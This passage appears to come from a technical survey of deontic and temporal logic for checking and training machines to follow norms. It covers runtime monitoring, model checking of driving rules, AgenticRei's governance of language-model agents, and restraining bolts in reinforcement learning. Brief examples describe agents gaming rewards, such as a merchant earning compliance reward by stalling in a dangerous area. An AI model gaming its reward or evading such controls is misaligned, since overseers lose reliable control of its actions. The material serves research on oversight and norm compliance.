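Only the version without time has a documented, working solver. Cabalar and Moar built this solver, deolingo, on top of an existing ASP solver. It can explain in ordinary English why an act is permitted or forbidden. When a set of rules has no answer set, a separate mode can identify which act is both obligatory and forbidden, which would be hard to find by hand in a long regulation. Cabalar and Moar plan to add a temporal extension based on DeoTEL next.

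There has been some progress towards one. Manteiga Moar's master's thesis on the same tool, *Deolingo*, explored a connection to telingo. Deolingo's online documentation lists an option for running programs with temporal reasoning but doesn't mention repeaters, so users would presumably have to write the derivation and propagation rules themselves. Another possible route is a meta-program, which reads rules as data and works out their consequences without changes to the solver. Governatori's implementation of defeasible deontic logic works this way, and *Meta-Programming for Linear-time Temporal Answer Set Programming* (Hahn, Nemes and colleagues, 2026) applies the technique to temporal ASP. Davide Soldà has meanwhile moved on to planning with norms, and *B* (Soldà and Eiter, 2025) presents a separate language for it.

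## Can a system be checked against temporal obligations before and during use?

Engineers can use theorem provers and logic programs to work out what a machine ought to do, but they also need to check whether it complies. Before use, they can apply model checking, which searches all possible runs of a model of the system for one that violates a requirement. During use, they can apply monitoring, also called runtime verification, which examines a single run as it happens.

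Bollig (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification* that model checking is only as reliable as the model. A model that leaves out detail may contain runs that could never happen in reality, so a violation found in it can be a false alarm. Monitoring, Bollig adds, works even when only the manufacturer knows the system's design. But a monitor observes only the beginning of a run, so its verdict may be "true", "false" or "unknown".

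### Which duties can a monitor judge?

Suppose a hospital robot gives a drug at minute 2 without having checked the patient's identity. An alarm rings at minute 20 and the robot answers it at once. By minute 60 the robot has neither recorded the dose nor reported it to the pharmacy. A monitor that knows nothing about the robot's design would reach these verdicts:

| Duty | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 13 | Minute 60 |
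|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never give a drug before checking | unknown | violated | violated | violated |
| Record each dose within ten minutes | unknown | unknown | violated | violated |
| Eventually report to the pharmacy | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Eventually answer every alarm | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The robot violates the first duty at minute 2, and nothing it does later can change that. The second duty has a deadline at minute 12, so its violation is certain once that minute has passed. The monitor can never declare the third duty violated, because the robot could always report later. If the robot does report, the monitor can declare the duty fulfilled for good. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls the beginning of a run "definitive" when it settles a question in this way.

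The beginning of a run is never enough to determine whether the robot fulfills the fourth duty, because the robot may still answer an alarm it has ignored so far, and another alarm may always ring. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) gives a rule of the same form, that every request will eventually be answered, as an example of a rule that cannot be monitored.

Broersen's smoker exploits the same gap. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) makes the gap part of its definition of a violation, so nobody can violate an obligation that has no deadline.

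Model checking can find violations of "eventually report" because a finite model shows which behaviour can repeat. If the robot's controller can alternate forever between fetching supplies and answering alarms without ever reporting, that run violates the obligation.

A monitor can also reach more verdicts if it has a model of the system. If the model includes the fact that the robot loses access to the pharmacy's computer at midnight, the monitor can declare a violation then. In one of Bollig's examples, a system produces either an error or a harmless signal, and does so only once. When the harmless signal arrives, the monitor can rule out an error. If faulty runs look exactly like correct ones from outside, no monitor can detect the fault. Engineers can use model checking to look for this problem in advance.

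A deadline can pass without any event that would trigger a check by the monitor. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) handles this by adding an empty observation at the current time, so the monitor can detect an overdue duty even when no events occur. Until a deadline expires, the monitor reports the duty as not yet violated.

### Does the car have the duty at all?

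Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, built a model checker that tests whether a system has a given obligation, whereas an ordinary model checker tests whether a system meets a requirement. They use Horty's dominance ought, under which a car ought to bring about whatever all its undominated actions guarantee. The car's duties then depend on the values its controller gives to possible futures, so a designer may want to check that these values produce the intended duties.

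Their first case study is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of six driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division. They left out a rule about areas with limited visibility and a rule about avoiding accidents where possible, because both were too vague to formalise. In words, their versions of the other four are:

| Rule | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Do not hit someone from behind | The car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead |
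| Do not cut in recklessly | The car ought to see to it that, always, if it cuts in, it does not do so recklessly |
| Right of way is given, not taken | The car ought to see to it that, always, if it has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed. All the cars together ought to see to it that one of them is granted right of way |
| A car need not wait forever for a perfect gap | If the car wants to change lanes, it is permitted not to hold back until it is granted right of way |

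Formalising the rules required some choices that were not apparent in the English. In the version of the first rule given here, the duty no longer applies once a collision is inevitable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also offer a version in which the car ought to refrain from deliberately causing a collision. That duty still applies when a collision is inevitable, but the car then fulfils it trivially.

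The third rule caused more trouble. In the first attempt, each car ought to see to it that it doesn't proceed unless every other car gives way. This implies that a car that skids on a wet road and can't help proceeding ought to make every other car give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found this unreasonable and replaced the formula with the one in the table, but the replacement has the same fault. If the car is certain to proceed, "if it has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed" can be true only if it has been granted right of way, so the car ought to see to it that it is granted right of way.

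They also criticise RSS for making a car responsible only for accidents between itself and another car. A driver who keeps braking may make the driver behind brake too, so that a third car runs into the second. In stit logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it. They argue that if a car need not refrain from facilitating an accident between others, it may facilitate one.

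The criticism of RSS seems right, but it follows directly from the limit on responsibility, without the theorem. The formula is also too strong for the example, because it means that the car's action guarantees the accident, whereas repeated braking only makes one more likely.

### Checking the duties of a highway controller

The model-checking algorithm works on a controller described as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. Each transition has a number, such as the time left before a collision. The value of a run can be the lowest of these numbers, or a sum in which later ones count for less. The algorithm then has three steps:

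1. For each action available now, find the highest and lowest values of the runs that begin with it.
2. Discard an action if the lowest value of some other action is above its highest.
3. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether every remaining action guarantees the required result. If so, the car has the obligation.

The second step compares whole ranges of values. It would miss the duty to pack a blood sample in ice before taking the lift, because the ranges with and without ice overlapped, even though ice was better whether or not the lift worked.

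Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented the algorithm and ran it on a model of a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. In the first model, another car could cause a collision in nearly every state. The checker found that the controlled car had no duty to avoid collisions in those states, even at the next step, because none of its own actions could guarantee avoiding one.

In a second model, a car could collide with another only if the other car drove aggressively and the first did not yield. When yielding had a high value, the first car had a duty to avoid a collision at the next step. When not yielding had a high value, it lost that duty and gained permission to drive aggressively. Other values created a different problem, in which an ambulance that ought to cruise politely was not permitted to leave the highway early.

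These results make the checker useful for catching numbers that produce the wrong duties. Establishing that the car will fulfil its duties requires a separate check of the controller's behaviour.

Their results on how duties persist are weaker than they look. If a car ought to ensure something at the next moment and acts optimally now, it still has that duty when the next moment comes. But by acting optimally it has already guaranteed the result, so it can no longer violate the duty. A car that acts badly now may have no such duty at the next moment, although this is the case where a persisting duty would matter.

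### A logic for fairness over time

Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, extend SDL with "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" on single timelines, and with "all" and "some". They write "forbidden" as ¬P. A system x counts as fair if it does not consider sensitive attributes such as race or gender. Its fairness is stable if it is always fair, and transient if it is fair at one time and unfair at another. Their main formulas about fairness and explainability include:

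- Ethical(x) → always Fair(x)
- Biased(x) → ¬Ethical(x)
- ¬Biased(x) until Fair(x)
- Ethical(x) → Transparent(x)
- Retrofitted(x) → Ethical(x), where "retrofitted" means that an external algorithm explains the system's decisions

None of these formulas contains the obligation operator O. Priya and Rao say such formulas characterise an ideal system that complies with its obligations. An unfair system therefore fails to count as ethical under them, but it does not violate a duty.

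The formulas also have unwanted consequences. The first and last together imply that attaching an explanation algorithm to any system makes it fair forever. Another formula is meant to exclude intermittent fairness by requiring "always (¬Fair until Fair)" of a system that isn't always fair. But "¬Fair until Fair" is true whenever the system will be fair at some point, so a system that alternated between fair and unfair every day would satisfy the requirement.

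Priya and Rao tested COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and a system that decides on loan applications. They used Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, to examine recorded decisions in public datasets. As they point out, this is not model checking. The results are not claims about the systems in use.

| System | Property | Reported result |
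|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | always P(prior offences → assessed) | satisfied |
| COMPAS | O(sensitive attributes not considered → assessed) | not satisfied |
| COMPAS | ¬P(sensitive attributes considered → labelled a reoffender) | not satisfied |
| COMPAS | ¬P(no prior offences → labelled a reoffender) | not satisfied |
| COMPAS | always (labelled a reoffender → eventually P(appeal)) | satisfied |
| Loans | always (applies → O(approved or not approved)) | satisfied |
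| Loans | always (good credit or good income → approved) | satisfied |
| Loans | O(two applicants are similar → same decision) | not satisfied |
| Loans | ¬P(sensitive attributes considered → approved) | not satisfied |
| Loans | always (rejected → eventually P(appeal)) | satisfied |

Priya and Rao conclude that both systems use sensitive attributes and are unethical. The tests don't support this, because several formulas don't express what they were meant to. The first loan property is a tautology inside O, so no lender could fail it. The three bans put ¬P in front of an implication, and forbidding "if A then B" requires A to be true and B false. In the loan data, "sensitive attributes considered" is true of an applicant exactly when the applicant is a woman. The ban therefore requires every applicant to be a woman who is rejected, so a fair lender would fail it.

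The links to the data cause further errors. For COMPAS, "assessed" depends on a column that, in the public data, marks people who went on to reoffend, so the second property requires everyone who is not African-American to have reoffended. For loans, an applicant counts as able to appeal exactly when the application was rejected, so the system passes the last test by definition.

The obligation operator O adds nothing to these tests beyond a plain requirement. The printed algorithm treats O as a function that returns true or false, and no axioms constrain which value it returns. Z3 can therefore make any obligation true whatever the data contain, so the algorithm could not have rejected the two properties that begin with O. In the worked proof for one of them, the formula given to Z3 has no O. The temporal operators also have no effect, because the algorithm assigns each person the same facts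 at every time.

An obligation operator would be useful if an unfair decision created a further obligation, such as a duty to review it. In Priya and Rao's process, a failed check leads to retraining, but the logic does not represent that step. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, did run a model checker on a prototype. They classify an autonomous system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then query the model in temporal logic.

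### Consent and withdrawal

Some bipolar patients spend more during manic episodes, so researchers hope to detect such episodes from financial data. Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, wrote rules for a system that would collect these data. Three of them are:

- O(withdraws at t → always after t, consent is not valid)
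- F((collects data or uses data) ∧ consent is not valid)
- F(collects a field ∧ the field identifies someone ∧ the field is not necessary for the research)

Adedeji and colleagues tested only the rules, without real data or a running system. Z3 first found the rules consistent, but in a model where the system collected no data. They then described a violation of each rule, such as using data after a withdrawal, and Z3 found every one inconsistent with the rules. A positive test confirmed that the rules still allowed the system to collect data when it met all the requirements.

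These tests treat the rules as hard constraints, so they have the same problem as writing the stop-sign rule with "necessarily". If a real system used data after a withdrawal, this version of the rules could not determine what it should do next, such as delete the results. The first rule is also too strict, because it means that someone who withdraws consent can never validly give it again.

### Ranking violations instead of excluding them

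In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using formal rules throughout an AI model's development, for example to generate training examples. Their small C program compares possible actions by the rules each would violate. Every rule has a priority, and the program ranks two actions by which has fewer violations at the highest priority where they differ. In one scenario, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), while lying violates only truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks the lie higher, though it can still report it as a violation. If two actions violate the same number of rules at every priority, the program reports that its rules do not decide between them.

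The rules take forms such as "never deliberate_lie" and do not use the obligation operator O. The program compares violations directly, so it can choose the lesser of two wrongs, which Adedeji and colleagues' constraints cannot do. But Drechsler and Plump ran it only on toy scenarios in which someone had already specified what each action would violate.

They specified rules about time but did not run them. One requires authorisation before a dangerous action, using a stored fact much like "checked" in the hospital robot's rule:

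always (dangerous_action → authorized)

Another rule is meant to require assistance within two steps of detecting a threat to life. It uses next_a, an operator from a hardware specification language. In that language, next_a[1..2] requires the condition to hold at both of the next two steps, so assisting only once would violate the rule. The related operator next_e requires the condition to hold at least once in the period, which is what an achievement obligation needs.

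### Duties for agents driven by language models

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) applies deontic rules to agents that use a language model to choose actions, such as installing software or sending messages to other agents. Its system, AgenticRei, intercepts each action before it happens. A separate program then blocks the action unless the rules explicitly permit it, so the decision doesn't depend on the language model's understanding of the rules.

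A permission can come with a duty. In one example, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must notify the company's chief information security officer if it does. The rules can also contain dispensations, which waive a duty in particular circumstances, much as an emergency suspended the duty to quarantine.

Another kind of rule determines which of two conflicting rules prevails. A company might forbid agents to export regulated data but permit it for agents with a credential from the compliance office. The policy states explicitly that the permission overrides the ban. It also names the compliance office as the required issuer, so an agent can't use a credential from anyone else to get the exception.

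AgenticRei can stop a forbidden export, but it cannot make an agent send a notification. It adds the text of the duty to the result the agent receives after installing the software. Another component records the duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it. The obligation has a function here because it stays on record as something the agent still has to do and may fail to do.

However, the deadline comes from the component that tracks duties, not from the notification rule as Joshi and colleagues print it. Someone who checked only the rules therefore could not tell whether a notification was late.

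Joshi and colleagues have run a prototype that took less than 10 milliseconds per decision in preliminary measurements. It simulates the credential check by comparing the issuer's name with a list instead of verifying a signature. They are still working on connecting it to agent software in commercial use.

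## How are temporal obligations imposed on agents that learn?

AgenticRei can block a forbidden action, but it does not change how the agent chooses its actions. If the agent learns by reinforcement, engineers can also build norms into its training.

In reinforcement learning, each action an agent takes moves its environment from one state to another and brings a numerical reward, which can be negative. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it arrives one step later and 8.1 if two steps later.

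A learning agent's reward usually depends only on the current state and action, which is not enough to enforce the rule that a hospital robot must check a patient's identity before giving a drug. If the state records only the robot's location, a robot at the bed is in the same state whether or not it has checked, so any penalty for giving the drug would apply in both cases. A policy that assigns one action to that state also fails, because the robot will either check forever or give the drug without checking.

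### How large must the penalty be?

The solution is to add a small automaton, a device with a fixed set of states that changes state as the robot acts.

| State of the automaton | If the robot checks | If the robot gives the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | changes to "checked" | violation, stays "unchecked" |
| Checked | stays "checked" | changes to "unchecked" |

The agent now learns over pairs of states, such as "at the bed, unchecked" and "at the bed, checked". The policy can select checking in the first pair and giving the drug in the second, and a penalty can apply only to doses given without a check.

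Suppose each dose earns a reward of 10, a check takes one step and earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot complies only if the penalty p for an unchecked dose is larger than the number in the last column.

| Situation | Value of checking first | Value of never checking | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient | 9 | 10 − p | 1 |
| One patient, and 20% of checks reveal the wrong patient | 7.2 | 10 − p | 2.8 |
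| An endless queue of patients | 47.4 | 100 − 10p | 5.3 |

In the second row, a robot that finds the wrong patient leaves and earns nothing, while a robot that never checks earns 10 no matter who receives the drug. The penalty therefore has to be larger where mistakes are more common. In the third row, every check also delays all later doses. The norm is the same in all three rows, but a penalty of 2 would enforce it only in the first.

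### Filtering actions with a theorem prover

A supervisor that removes forbidden actions avoids the need to choose a penalty. Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced such a "normative supervisor" in 2021, and Neufeld's *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) develops it further. At each step, the supervisor translates the agent's situation and the norms into a defeasible deontic logic. A theorem prover then works out which actions comply, and the agent chooses the compliant action it values most. If no action complies, the supervisor recommends a "lesser evil".

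The main test was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The player normally earns points by eating ghosts, but a "vegan" norm forbids this. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, cite two average results for the supervisor, 0.02 and 0.04 violations per game.

The filter has difficulty with deadlines because it checks one step at a time. Suppose the hospital robot must record a dose within ten minutes but walks to a distant ward instead. Each step may be permissible, but by the time a violation is imminent, the robot may be too far away to record the dose in time.

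Neufeld's second technique uses the prover's verdicts during training. The agent learns two objectives, its original task and avoiding punishments for violations. Neufeld concludes that both techniques are effective but flawed and work best together. The prover also makes training slow because it has to run whenever the agent enters a new state.

### Penalising violations with restraining bolts

A restraining bolt replaces the prover with automata that engineers build before training. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and named it after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The bolt gives the agent extra reward for satisfying formulas in LTLf, the version of linear temporal logic for finite timelines. A standard procedure turns each formula into an automaton like the one for the identity check.

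*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows that rewarding compliance can backfire. In its example, a merchant earns 50 points for collecting a resource and 100 for unloading it at a market. A norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the merchant receives a reward r at every step at which it has not broken the norm. With a discount factor of 0.9, r must exceed 103.1 to make leaving the wood alone worthwhile. But the merchant can also collect r by staying in a dangerous area and repeatedly failing to escape. Finishing the journey is more valuable than this only if r is below 60, so no value of r meets both conditions.

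They therefore penalise violations instead, much as Anderson defined obligation by what happens when someone fails to meet it. In the merchant's case, any penalty above 103.1 works, and there is no upper limit because stalling no longer earns anything.

Each kind of obligation has its own violation formula. Here q is the event that triggers the obligation, p is what the agent must do, and δ is the deadline.

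| Obligation | Violation formula | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | eventually (q ∧ ¬p) | An alarm rings and the robot does not answer at once |
| Achievement | eventually (q ∧ (¬p until δ)) | Ten minutes pass after a dose before the robot records it |
| Maintenance | eventually (q ∧ (¬δ until ¬p)) | The robot arrives at the bed and gives the drug before checking |

The last row expresses the identity rule as a duty not to give the drug, with the check as its deadline. Under the achievement formula, a record made exactly at the deadline is late.

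After a violation, the automaton resets so that it can detect and penalise the next one. However, a robot that misses the deadline for recording a dose has no reason to record it late unless the designer adds another norm.

Neufeld and colleagues tested three sets of norms in a larger version of the merchant game, with 5,000 rounds of training for each.

| Norms | Penalties | What the merchant learned |
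|---|---|---|
| Avoid dangerous areas. If attacked in one, give up your goods | 5 and 120 | It gave up its goods in the first area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second |
| Take no wood, unless you have none | 100, cancelled by a reward of 100 when the exception applies | It took wood once |
| Reach the market before sunset | 50 | It took a shorter and less profitable route |

The first set is a contrary-to-duty case. It works because each norm has its own penalty, so a merchant who has entered a dangerous area can still avoid the larger penalty.

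### Computing the penalties

The designers found these penalties by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replaced this method with an algorithm in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. The designer ranks the norms, and the algorithm finds every policy that is best for some set of penalties. From these, it picks the policy that minimises violations of the first norm, then of the second, and so on, considering the merchant's earnings last. It then computes the smallest penalties that make this policy optimal. For the contrary-to-duty norms, these were 2.9 and 67.7 instead of 5 and 120.

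In another test, reaching the market before sunset had priority over avoiding dangerous areas, and the only route there led through one. The merchant crossed that area but avoided a second, more profitable one. When the ban on dangerous areas was the only norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. Neufeld's dissertation opens with a similar case from an Isaac Asimov story, in which a robot circles a selenium deposit because two of its laws require opposite actions with equal force.

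The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm had the smaller penalty. On penalties alone, the merchant would do better to stay at home, but it travels because it can also earn money at the market. A penalty is therefore whatever must be added to the other rewards to produce the right behaviour. It doesn't measure how serious a violation is, and it may have to change if market prices do.

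The norms can also change after training. In a third test, permission to take wood came into force after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone and took wood from the second.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties minimises violations in order of priority. But the proof gives later violations less weight, so a policy that postpones violations can rank above one that commits fewer. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, two violations seven steps from now count for 0.96, which is less than one violation now. Finding the penalties also takes substantial computation, about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory for the sunset and danger norms.

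### Pac-Man with a deadline

The 2026 paper by Neufeld and colleagues uses neural networks, which can handle far more states than a table of values. It combines the vegan norm with two others. One requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, which conflicts with the vegan norm, and the other requires Pac-Man to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. The paper replaces the exact algorithm with a search that tries different penalties. The table gives averages for one of the two learning methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO).

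| Norms in training | Games in which Pac-Man missed the deadline | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | 6% | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Both | 4% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Both, and stop after eating a ghost | 3% | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

Meeting the deadline requires eating one ghost, so 1.03 is close to the fewest violations possible. In the last row, Pac-Man almost always stopped after eating a ghost.

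The results depended heavily on the learning method. With both norms, the other method, a deep Q-network (DQN), missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. PPO learned to avoid many ghosts that it was allowed to eat. When the norms permitted Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, it ate a blue ghost only 0.73 times per game, compared with 1.82 without norms.

Agents that learned from images of the screen could follow either the ban or the deadline alone, but training failed when the two conflicted. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this failure to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and the penalty at 100 points, which makes the connection hard to learn. Other achievement obligations would pose the same difficulty.

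### Constraining the policy without changing the reward

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) express norms in a logic rather than in the reward. Their Expected Act Utilitarian logic adapts Horty's theory to uncertain environments by comparing the expected values of actions. An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure something if all its optimal policies ensure it. The content of an obligation can include a probability, as in "with probability at least 0.75, never fly over the playground".

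The model checker finds the optimal policy, removes every action the policy does not use, and tests whether what remains satisfies the formula. The reported checks of obligations took 20 to 25 seconds on a 50,000-state model of a pole balanced on a cart.

If the optimal policy fails the test, a second algorithm adjusts it. The main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and the fastest route crosses a playground. The algorithm changes the policy until the probability of avoiding the playground reaches 0.75, then improves the expected reward for as long as the probability stays above that level. The expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120, while the probability stayed near the threshold.

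The drone can now comply, but the logic does not explain why it should. Under the logic's definition of obligation, a drone whose optimal policy crosses the playground has no obligation to avoid it. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) answers this by positing two rewards, an explicit one that represents the mission and an implicit one that represents the norms. An agent that satisfies the norms acts optimally under the implicit reward, which nobody has to write down. But the paper acknowledges a circularity, because assigning values to the implicit reward might itself require stating the norms in logic. In practice, the formula then serves as the norm, and the theory that derives duties from value adds little.

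Another version of the drone's rule allows it to cross the playground if it visits a checkpoint where its cargo is inspected. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's formula, a drone that crosses the playground with probability at least 0.75 must visit the checkpoint with probability above 0.9. The formula doesn't require the inspection to come first, though "no playground until checkpoint" would. The formula also permits a drone to cross the playground 74% of the time without any inspection.

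The policy that visited the checkpoint had an expected reward below 40. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that it could not change course after the visit because it chose actions by location alone, like the robot that could not tell whether it had checked. An automaton that recorded the visit would solve this problem, and they say the checkpoint route would then be better.

One approach handles contrary-to-duty obligations by examining the states that follow a violation. In one test, a drone ought to reach a checkpoint next, but if the wind blows it north, it ought to return to its starting point. Placing the drone in the northern state confirmed that it had this second duty.

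### A gap in the proof for constrained improvement

Makarova and Abbas start from a policy that satisfies the constraint and improve it one state at a time. In each state, the algorithm considers only actions that leave a high enough probability of satisfying the constraint and selects the one with the highest expected reward. It stops when no change helps. They state that the final policy always satisfies the constraint and that no single permitted change would improve it.

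The first part does not hold for the algorithm as printed. Suppose a robot must eventually deliver a sample with probability at least 0.9, but gets more reward by waiting in the corridor. Its initial policy is to deliver. To test waiting, the algorithm calculates the probability of delivery if the robot waits once and then returns to the old policy, under which it is certain to deliver. Waiting passes this test and has the higher reward, so the new policy is to wait at every step, and the robot never delivers. Recomputing the probability under the new policy before accepting it would prevent this.

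The policies in the published experiments satisfied their constraints but were not always good. The two test environments had four and six states. In one test in the six-state environment, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best policy had a value of 78.71. Random exploration helped it escape such policies, but when a rule required a robot to avoid a hazard until it reached its goal, the algorithm found the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs, even at the best setting.

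### Planning on a frozen lake

*Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions* (Schmitt, 2025) combines reinforcement learning with answer set planning. The agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into holes, and it slips sideways on 20% of moves. Schmitt added a "traverser" that moves across the ice on a fixed route. The agent must not step onto the traverser's tile, and if it does, it must continue straight ahead.

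A planner written for telingo, the solver for temporal answer set programs, overrides the learned policy at some steps. It plans a fixed number of steps ahead and selects a path with few violations. Its model of the lake is incomplete because it treats the ice as not slippery and the traverser as stationary.

Planning made learning faster, and the agents learned norms about fixed features, such as staying on tiles away from holes. They had trouble with the traverser and with contrary-to-duty norms. The duty to continue straight ahead depends on the previous move, which the agent's state did not include. The planner could also stall: when the traverser blocked one of two routes, the agent turned toward the other, then turned back if the traverser moved there too. The duty to reach the goal had a higher priority but did not prevent this, because the planner counted a violation only at the last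 step of each plan.

Schmitt also compared three ways to enforce norms:

- A filter that allowed only the actions with the fewest immediate violations had mixed results and sometimes made the agent too cautious.
- Replanning whenever the policy was about to violate a norm made nearly all policies worse. With many norms, some violation was almost always imminent, so the flawed planner took over.
- Penalties for particular actions in particular states gave the best results for avoiding the traverser, because they came from the environment and did not rely on the planner's model.

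### How do the methods compare?

| Method | After a violation | Exceptions | Deadlines | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative supervisor | Recommends a lesser evil | Defeasible rules | Does not plan ahead for them | Checks each action, provided the facts are correct |
| Restraining bolts | A separate penalty for each norm | A reward cancels the penalty | LTLf formulas | The optimal policy minimises discounted violations, if the penalties are computed exactly |
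| Expected Act Utilitarian logic | Checks duties in the states that follow | The designer writes them into the formula | The logic can express them, but the tests did not include any | A model checker can verify the probability for a finished policy |
| FrozenLake planner | Difficult to learn | Priorities among norms | Only within the planning horizon | None |

Restraining bolts are the best choice for norms about time because they are the only method here that has handled deadlines successfully in tests. Their guarantee is weaker in practice, since training may not find the optimal policy and the Pac-Man agents used penalties found by search.

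Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained agents to pursue reward alone while a filter blocked every violation of an obligation. Without the filter, the learned policies would have satisfied the obligation less than 20% of the time on average. An agent that never experiences the consequences of a violation has no reason to learn to avoid it, so the filter has to stay in place after training.

### Do penalties turn duties into prices?

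An agent that maximises reward treats a parking fee and a parking fine alike, although only the fine means the driver has done something wrong. Suppose the hospital robot serves an endless queue of patients and complies when the penalty for an unchecked dose is 6. If the hospital doubles the reward for each dose because the ward is behind schedule, the penalty needed to ensure compliance rises to about 10.5, so the robot stops checking.

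One reply is that the penalty is only a training tool. If the designer ranks the norm above the mission and computes the penalty accordingly, no extra reward can outweigh a violation in the environment used to compute it. The robot stopped checking because the reward changed but the penalty stayed the same.

But a strict ranking can stop an agent from acting at all. Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car that stays in the garage because its highest priority is to avoid collisions and any trip carries some risk. They therefore let a large improvement on a less important norm outweigh a small loss on a more important one. This seems unavoidable in an uncertain world, but it gives up the claim that duties can never be traded off.

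Keeping norms out of the reward, as Makarova and Abbas recommend, makes the trade-off easier to see but doesn't remove it. A threshold of 0.75 lets the drone cross the playground on a quarter of its flights and provides no incentive to exceed it. Another version of the algorithm, which followed both goals at once, avoided the playground almost always, with an expected reward slightly below 110. The threshold version earned about ten points more but lost most of that extra safety.

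The better reply is that a fee leaves no record of wrongdoing, whereas the automaton records a violation however much the agent gained from it. Operators can count violations, investigate them and correct the penalties. They can therefore still tell a fine from a fee, even though the distinction plays no part in the agent's calculations.

### How far are the tests from real systems?

All these experiments used games or small simulations. None involved a physical robot, a vehicle on a road or an agent driven by a language model, and the Pac-Man tests combined at most three norms. Training one Pac-Man policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core. The search for penalties covered 100 combinations, with five policies trained for each, so it takes about 2,500 core-hours for a set of norms if each policy needs 20 million steps.

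The agents also received correct labels for everything the norms mentioned, such as whether Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. A hospital robot would have to determine from its sensors whether it had checked the right patient. Neufeld and colleagues warn that faulty labels would lead to undeserved and missed punishments, and they say that recognising labels from images would be a significant step toward practical use. They plan to study larger sets of norms in settings such as autonomous driving.

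## Where do the rules come from, and can they be complete?

The Pac-Man agents learned to follow norms that their designers had already chosen. A deontic logic likewise derives consequences from rules but can't supply the initial rules. Designers can ask experts to write them, generate them with a formal test, or take them from what people say and do.

### Codes written by experts

A top-down system reaches ethical conclusions only if someone has specified its rules and priorities correctly. Dennis and Perea del Olmo call this the ethical knowledge engineering problem, and their own medical program illustrates it. The 88-year-old patient may have stomach bleeding but refuses treatment. Three of the program's default rules are:

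- A patient with anaemia is not in their right mind.
- If a patient is not in their right mind, their refusal does not count.
- A patient with a living will is in their right mind. This rule overrides the first.

The program therefore recommends treating the patient despite her refusal, unless she has a living will. That may be right for her, but the first two rules also discount the refusal of anyone with mild anaemia, and the third applies regardless of what the living will says. A theorem prover would not detect either problem, because the rules are consistent.

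Formalising legislation also requires such choices. Lawniczak and Benzmüller point out that the EU's AI Act allows some otherwise banned uses of biometric identification if they are "strictly necessary" for certain purposes, which is a matter of degree. The Act also lets authorities approve an assessment body only if it has met certain requirements, and obliges the authorities to investigate if the body no longer meets them. Read literally, the Act requires the body to meet the requirements only before approval, so a body that later fails to meet them violates nothing. Whoever formalises the Act must decide whether to accept that reading, and so whether the duty to investigate is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

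Experts may find it easier to judge cases than to state rules. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built a system that learns from such judgements. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) describes and criticises the system. In one case, a patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and the machine must decide whether to notify a supervisor. Each option gets a score for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Notifying might score (0, 1, −2) and not notifying (0, −1, 2). The Andersons followed biomedical ethicists in taking "don't notify" as the correct answer. From cases like this, the system learned that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision when the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

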